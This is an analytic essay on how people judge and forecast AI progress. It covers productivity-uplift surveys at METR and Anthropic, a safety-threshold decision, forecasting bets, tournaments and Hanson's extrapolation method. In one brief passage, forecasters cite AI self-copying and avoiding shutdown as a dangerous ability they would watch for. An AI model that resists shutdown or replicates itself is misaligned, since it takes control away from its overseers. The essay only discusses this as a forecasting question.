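METR could do a limited check of the largest claims. Seven people had reported a value uplift of 10x or more on at least two of the three questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and METR is confident that both had overstated their uplift. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

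This check supports some scepticism about extreme answers. It doesn't show whether the median is too high, because METR picked the seven for their extreme answers, and anyone who overestimates by an unusually large amount is likely to end up in such a group. METR thinks averages as high as those in its results are plausible, but suspects that people would give lower numbers if they thought for longer.

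The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the rate was much higher among its staff and their acquaintances. People with strong views about AI may be more willing to finish a long survey, so the medians are not good estimates for technical workers in general.

METR also asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. Nobody actually had to give up the money, so these answers may not be better evidence than a reported multiplier. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries, and some people's answers exceeded their entire estimated pay.

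### A safety decision based on 16 opinions

Companies use impressions like these to make safety decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's safety policy would require the company to identify the most immediate risks from AI pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

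Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. It reported in the model's system card that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools and software around it. At first, however, 11 had said this was unlikely, three had said it was likely, and two had said the model could already do it.

Anthropic contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Some of them had given other answers that didn't fit this view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

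Asking people to explain inconsistent answers is sensible, but Anthropic didn't ask the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. Employees may also feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a minor problem. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

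One of the five never directly gave a new answer, so METR (2026) objected in its original review of the risk report that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. After the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

The more serious problem was the list of possible answers. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was impossible. A 40% chance is much too high to ignore if crossing the threshold is dangerous. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

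METR also criticised the survey's wording. The introduction told employees that their answers would be a main input to the threshold decision. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which could have nudged people towards a low estimate. METR cited its developer trial as a further reason for doubt, since people who misjudge how much AI helps them today may be even worse at judging what a model could do with better tools.

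METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The employees' conclusion was probably correct, although their survey was poor evidence for it.

The 16 employees also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Anthropic reports answers from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a median of 100% (2x). Different jobs could explain some of this range, as they did for the programmer and the theorist who got different results from the same model. Employees may also have interpreted the question differently, with some estimating speed and others value.

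### Four times as productive, less than twice as fast

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. Anthropic reports a wide range of answers, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean suits multipliers because it treats 2x and 8x as equally far from 4x.) Yet Anthropic's best estimate was that AI had sped up the company's overall progress by less than 2x.

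Both figures could be right. Anthropic's explanation is that people finish individual tasks faster, but the research doesn't speed up as much because they still have to test promising ideas in large experiments. Those experiments need computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers write code faster. If the 4x figure refers to speed, employees may also be using AI for many tasks that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing.

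Anthropic gives a second kind of evidence for its lower figure. In the first weeks of using Mythos, employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on claims of success, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

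*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, finds the 4x figure too vague to use and works out what it would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having employees who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The post calls this "serial labor acceleration" and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x for the true figure. Believing in a literal 4x would move the author's median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to 1.3 years.

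The post also gives a simple model of how faster employees speed up AI progress. Let L be the factor by which AI accelerates the employees, and C the factor by which computing power for experiments increases. Research then speeds up by

L^0.55 × C^0.45

The exponents are guesses about how much labour and computing power each contribute. Research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress in this model, and the remaining third comes from using more computing power to train models. If computing power grows at its usual rate, AI therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓:

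| Acceleration of employees (L) | Speed of research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 4x | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 5.3x | 2.50x | 2.00x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

Even a literal 4x is therefore compatible with overall progress below 2x, though only just. Redwood objects to Anthropic's further claim that uplift would have to be roughly ten times what its staff reported for overall progress to double. That would be 40x, whereas progress doubles at 5.3x in Redwood's model. The author warns that the formula becomes less reliable for accelerations above about 30x, but 5.3x is well below that.

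The strength of this objection depends mostly on the exponent for labour. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a 40x acceleration to only double overall progress. Redwood considers values as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with 0.3 a 40x acceleration would speed up progress by about 2.3x, not far from Anthropic's claim. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing its own exponent and the exact question it asked employees. Without the question, readers can't tell whether the 4x is a literal acceleration, a speed uplift on current tasks, or a general sense that the model helps a lot.

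### Estimating uplift from code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI had not sped up the other half of their work. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

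That model makes a specific assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that changing this assumption made surprisingly little difference to the uplift. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move most of their time to other work, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding by about 23x. The time they save would give an uplift of 2.75x. If extra code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to have sped up coding by only about 4x, and the uplift is 3.07x.

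The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting lines for this reason, and developers in their trial wrote more code with AI but took longer. Kwa estimates from that trial, very roughly, that AI made code 1.83 times as long. The uplift is 1.84x to 2.08x after correcting for the longer code and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

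Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic by late 2025. Code output was then 2.5 times the old level, and it later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that old level, so a switch from concise human code to wordy AI code can't explain most of the later growth. But researchers may also write barely useful code because writing it now takes little effort, or because working with an agent is fun. Kwa reports plenty of such code at METR, including a website for monitoring agents and a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks.

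Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x, and he thinks the uplift is probably above 2x. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. In Redwood's model, an uplift of 2.5x would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.4x, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than 2x. Kwa's estimate is well above Redwood's guess of 1.55x for the uplift, though he used code from a later period, when employees had more experience with strong models.

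Anthropic's later assessments have been similar to its assessment of Mythos. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate its research was in line with current trends. Neither statement clarifies what employees mean when they report a large uplift.

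### Productivity is not the same as capability

A model can be highly capable at a task and still slow its user down. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from the same projects without human help. The agents fell short on documentation, tests and coding style. A developer who has to find and fix those faults might lose time even if the model can do most of the work. The 19% slowdown therefore doesn't show that the models of 2025 couldn't program.

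Judging productivity is also unusually hard because it requires a comparison with work that never happened. People can check whether a model fixed a particular bug by running the program, but they have no similar test for whether it saved them three hours. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well researchers judge whether a model can do a given task, and even less about how well they judge how close AI is to matching people in general. Anthropic's experience with the early claims about Mythos suggests that people can also overestimate capabilities, particularly when it is unclear how much a person contributed, but that is one company's account of a handful of cases.

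When an engineer says that Claude has doubled her productivity, a forecaster should give that estimate less weight than a list of the tasks Claude completed and the help it needed with each. The list can still mislead if she remembers only the successes, but other people can check it.

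## Do new results settle the disagreement, and whose expectations have held up?

At an AI conference in the 2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky listened to a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered. They named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a high score on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AI systems were scoring 50% to 60% on these puzzles, and the panellist who named them was confident they wouldn't reach 80% or 90% in two years. A few months later, a new result reached about 70%.

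Yudkowsky tells this story in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks the panellists had been expressing an attitude rather than making a forecast. Someone who knows enough to rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to list lesser feats that AI won't manage in two years, and the panellists had no such list.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone waits to see what the others do. People leave when a fire alarm rings because they know everybody else has heard it too.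 He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Every earlier sign would be open to argument, so researchers wouldn't agree that AGI was near until somebody had built it.

The reactions to the Riemann proof fit this prediction, with Musk announcing superintelligence and LeCun pointing to the lack of a self-driving car. But researchers would probably argue the same way if AGI were still thirty years off, so their disagreement is not evidence of how close it is.

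One of several objections readers raised to Yudkowsky's essay concerns its historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that an invention can feel as distant to an expert shortly before it arrives as it did decades earlier. A reader replied that someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. In the same way, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a good forecaster will expect a fifty-year wait every year until it arrives. Wright's estimate may therefore have been reasonable. But a forecaster in his position should also have said that there was a 4% chance of success within two years, and confident statements that AGI is decades away usually leave out the chance that it arrives much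 sooner.

Yudkowsky wrote that some researchers would believe in AGI only once an AI seemed pretty smart in conversation, by which point, he thought, it would already be an AGI. Another objection, which a reader later raised, is that ChatGPT already seems that way. Either AGI arrived with the chatbots, as Agüera y Arcas believes, or good conversation was a weaker sign of AGI than Yudkowsky thought.

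A third reader questioned the comparison with fire alarms, arguing that people leave the building partly because they had drills at school. Perhaps researchers could also practise, the reader suggested, by choosing a signal in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would agree on the signal. But one person can commit to a signal alone, and others can then check whether that person's beliefs change when it appears.

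### When a machine passes the test

People who are impressed by AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, by saying that a task requires real intelligence and then deciding that it doesn't once a machine does it. In 2023, Marcus and Davis made the reverse accusation, that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the standard for AGI in order to declare it met.

Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive, but he defends the sceptics on this point. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a machine can do it with a trick, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that were of little use for anything else, although some people had thought that a computer would have to come closer to general intelligence before it could become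 world chess champion. Yudkowsky says that we learned much more about chess from this than about progress in AI.

He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because its designers had applied fairly general learning methods to the game. So researchers can sometimes tell a poor test from a real advance by looking at how the machine passed.

A sceptic can use this defence after every result, but if each success only shows that the test was poor, no success could change the sceptic's mind. Afterwards, an honest revision also looks the same as moving the goalposts, because both involve explaining why the test mattered less than it had seemed. To tell them apart, the sceptic needs to have written down beforehand the task, the conditions, and what they would conclude if a machine passed, though people usually leave out that conclusion.

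On Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the writer Scott Alexander, Marcus asked which of his claims had turned out to be wrong. He said his main one, made in 2022, was that purely scaling up the training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. A reader replied by quoting Marcus's old examples of questions that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 got wrong, and said that newer models handle all of them well. Their success refutes anyone who took the examples as a list of things language models would never do, but it doesn't refute the claim about scaling, because developers have since added other methods, such as reinforcement learning. Marcus would have avoided the argument if he had said at the time whether he meant the limits of scaling or the limits of all language models.

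*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a better way to commit in advance. For each of five kinds of task, including game playing, logistics and mathematics, it names an easier task that the author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that the author gave about a 20% chance. One easier task was to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, at the level of a typical ten-year-old. If AI does most of the harder tasks, the author expected too little, and if it fails at most of the easier ones, the author expected too much. A single yes-or-no test can't show errors in both directions as clearly.

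### A raven with a key in its mouth

A bet also puts a criterion in writing in advance, and each side has a reason to object to vague terms. In June 2022, OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2. When someone asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, it drew the right sort of thing but combined the parts wrongly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building AGI, and offered to bet. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* quotes his challenge.

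They agreed on five prompts. One was for a library scene in the style of stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven that holds a key in its mouth. Another was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. According to Surge AI, a company that tested image models against the bet's terms, Alexander would win if a model drew at least three of the five correctly by 1 June 2025, with ten tries at each. Surge puts the stake at $3,000, but Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* puts it at $100.

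Allowing ten tries per prompt made the terms generous, since Alexander could have won with a model that got nine out of ten pictures wrong. If the tries are independent, such a model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of drawing a given prompt correctly at least once in ten tries. If all five prompts are equally hard for it, it will pass at least the three Alexander needed about 77% of the time.

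Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluator decided they weren't good enough. Marcus also objected at the time. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, he traced the problem to a decades-old critique of neural networks and called compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts, his touchstone for AI.

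The following December, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an image model would win the bet in 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen of Surge AI. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that forecasters put the chance at 90%, and they were wrong. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that the newer generators still failed. One of them put a top hat on the cat in nine pictures out of ten, but it couldn't manage bells on tails or lipstick on foxes, and most of the basketballs that should have been red looked orange. It could handle some combinations almost every time and others almost never, whereas the calculation above assumes that errors are spread evenly over the prompts.

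About two and a half years into the bet, a reader who tried Imagen 3 found that it passed four of the five prompts, failing only on the raven (*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*). Alexander counts ChatGPT 4o's success in June 2025 as the definitive one.

Marcus granted that Alexander had a strong claim to winning on the specifics of the bet, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he disputed the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. Chen, who had expected Alexander to win, had also wondered how well the prompts measured a model's understanding of images. These doubts are fair, since there were only five prompts and people had been discussing them for three years. But Alexander had predicted that ordinary improvements would fix this kind of error, and they did fix the errors that he and Vitor had chosen together. That should count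 against Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as AGI, unless he can point to pictures that today's models still can't draw for the same reason. If they had also agreed to have someone write five new prompts just before the deadline, they would have learned more about the general ability.

### A bet that runs until the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. It covers ten tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals for testing AGI and AI on a par with leading humans. If a panel of judges finds that AI systems could do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus and Brundage write in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that these odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

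Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he can expect to profit only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus could accept the bet while believing that AI would probably do all ten tasks. He wins if AI can do only seven at the deadline, which most people would still consider an enormous achievement. A win for Marcus would therefore be evidence against Brundage's confidence but only weak evidence for Marcus's scepticism. If Brundage won, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's scepticism.

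Three of the tasks require AI to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's announcement thought these demanded substantially more than AGI, because hardly any people can do them. Even if AI does all the other tasks, Brundage can't win unless it also does at least one of these three. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

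The bet is still open. The Riemann proof has probably improved Brundage's chances, but the judges may have trouble deciding whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre, and whether AI counts as able to do the task if an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Marcus has already argued that the guidance matters.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, examined whether people who disagree about AI would converge if they argued carefully for weeks. The participants disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That question is about risk rather than capability, but the results help explain why new evidence settles so little.

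The experiment took place in April and May 2023, and the Institute published its report in 2024. Half of the 22 participants were sceptical about the danger and half were concerned. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

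The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

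This also happens outside AI. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together on their dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked people who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expects the answer to close 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants, or about 5%. Questions on many of the usual subjects of debate, including near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, would close even less of the gap.

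A small calculation shows why. Suppose a worried researcher puts the risk at 20% and a calm one puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. A test in 2030 will either find a dangerous ability or not. Each researcher's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The numbers below are invented, but they satisfy that rule.

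| | If the test finds the ability | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both think a finding is 50% likely | 25% and 1.8%, a gap of 23.2 points | 15% and 0.2%, a gap of 14.8 points |
| The worried one thinks it 90% likely, the calm one 10% | 21% and 5%, a gap of 16 points | 11% and 0.6%, a gap of 10.4 points |

In the first row, the gap may grow or shrink, but it still averages 19 points across the two outcomes. In the second row, the gap shrinks either way, because each outcome would surprise one of the researchers. Two people who expect the same near-term events can't expect those events to reduce their disagreement, which is about what comes later or what the events mean.

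The participants' long-range forecasts are consistent with this. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group reasoned from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

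The groups were small, and the Institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so other researchers may be easier to persuade. The experiment also ended before any of the 2026 systems existed. But one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is much like the hesitation in Latané and Darley's smoky room.

### Forecasts that were too slow

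The Institute had already collected forecasts in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI performance, and the participants had given low odds to what happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

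| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 9% forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. But if these four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because better language models helped with all four, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

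The forecasters overestimated direct air capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected it to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, but it removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple prediction of no change.

*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier set of forecasters also underestimated first-year progress on MATH and MMLU. The actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. The author and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

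The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts has continued to guess low. Late in 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

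A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any model. This is a good reason not to measure progress by the jump from one to five. But the experts were forecasting the score of the best single model, and a forecast for 2030 came true about five years early.

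The panel then underestimated time horizons. In April and May 2026, its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Mathematics produced the largest miss. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this estimate with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026. That solution still awaited full validation when he wrote, but the Riemann proof came a few weeks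 later. Defending a date 28 years away would take a very strict reading of the question, such as one that requires AI to solve the problem alone, since Alpöge guided Claude.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

Optimists have also made forecasts that failed, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades several of them. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the review rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The developer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proved theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he did.

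McLau's forecast failed, but he came much closer to the right date than the researchers who expected to wait until the 2050s. That comparison favours a bold forecaster, though his subject happened to be mathematics. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, were too optimistic about image models. They gave a 90% chance that Alexander would win his bet in 2023, but the models took roughly another year or more.

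AI 2027, a scenario written by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known attempt to describe fast progress in detail. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research, which leads to a surge in capabilities. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and he considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 13 to 17 months. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

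That grade comes from the AI Futures Project itself, which had to judge how its story corresponds to what happened. It also covers only the part of the story so far in which AI improves quickly by familiar means. The scenario became famous for its account of what happens once AI does most of the research, and we can't tell from a good score for the earlier years whether that part is right. Todd adds that the authors meant the scenario as their single most likely course of events, and that their median expectation was later.

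Todd's own forecasts for the Institute's panel also underestimated how fast AI would progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In 2026 AI also made the kind of progress on unsolved mathematics problems that he had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this progress, and Todd notes that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

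Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. But 18 months is three times as long as six, and if a forecast that AGI is two years away were off by the same factor, AGI could take six years. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is judging a debate in which he took a side. But he agreed with most forecasters, including the cautious ones, that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and it has had none.

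### Do better forecasters expect AGI sooner?

If the people who forecast benchmarks best also agreed with one another about the long run, their view would deserve extra weight. The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

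A survey about 2025 compared accuracy with people's timelines. At the start of that year, 421 people, mostly young AI professionals, forecast how AI would develop over the next twelve months. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results, among others:

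| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
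| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the tournament's superforecasters had, but they had to look only one year ahead. Some also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast for that benchmark was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and 10% too high afterwards.

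Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. They were also overconfident about revenue, since only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the true figure. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected such machines later scored very slightly better, but a difference that small would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Because 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, the test compares people with short timelines to people with somewhat longer ones, and includes hardly anyone who thinks such machines are a lifetime away.

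People who forecast benchmark scores accurately might not share a timeline for AGI, because they can disagree about how much the scores indicate about progress towards it. This is the main difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Those who expected slow progress on benchmarks and in mathematics were wrong, but the results are only weak evidence against those who expected rapid progress there and slow progress elsewhere.

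More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

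## What happens when impressions of progress are turned into dates?

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to estimate when AI will reach human level without asking anyone for a date. He asked researchers how far their own subfield had been from human-level ability 20 years earlier, and what fraction of that distance it had covered since. Researchers have at least watched this progress happen, so the question doesn't require them to predict the future of AI.

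If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in t years and the pace never changes, the whole distance takes t/f years. Subtracting the t years that have already passed gives the years left:

t/f − t = t(1 − f)/f

Hanson himself guessed that AI had come 5% to 10% of the way in 20 years, at least in the areas related to probability, which he knew best. By the formula, 10% leaves 180 years and 5% leaves 380, while an answer of 50% would have left only 20. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

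The result is very unstable when f is small. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between having come 4% of the way and 6%, but 4% leaves 480 years and 6% leaves 313. Most of the researchers Hanson asked gave small fractions. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), from a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, lists about 15 answers, including these:

| Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
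|---|---|---|---|
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | More than 3,980 |
| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | 1% | 1,980 |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings (2013) | Constraint satisfaction | Passed human level 20 years earlier | 0 |

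To get one date from such a range, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that AI reaches human level (HLAI) when the median subfield does. That date could be too late if people call a system AGI when only a few subfields have reached human level, or too early if AGI depends on subfields that don't exist yet.

### Language processing since 2013

Cardie's answer implied that language processing would reach human level in about 2093. Peter Norvig agreed. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Henry Kautz, another AI researcher, said in 2016 that language had come only 10% of the way, which implied a date near 2196.

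Ten years after Cardie's answer, GPT-4 scored highly on the bar exam. By late 2026, a language model had written an economics paper that a professor compared favourably with the work of second-year doctoral students.

Researchers still disagree about whether such models understand language. If the subfield is only halfway to human level, and Cardie was right about the first 20%, it covered the next 30% in 13 years, more than twice the earlier pace. If it has already reached human level, it covered the remaining 80% in those 13 years, about six times the earlier pace. If the pace stayed constant, the subfield is only a third of the way there.

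Other subfields may have kept closer to their old pace. Aaron Dollar told Hanson in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, and Yann LeCun said in November 2026 that no robot came close to an eight-year-old.

### Two surveys, ten times apart

A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a question much like Hanson's. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human level it had covered since they started. AI Impacts applied the formula to these answers and to Hanson's. The results are useful for testing the method but too old to serve as current forecasts.

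| Respondents | Number | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
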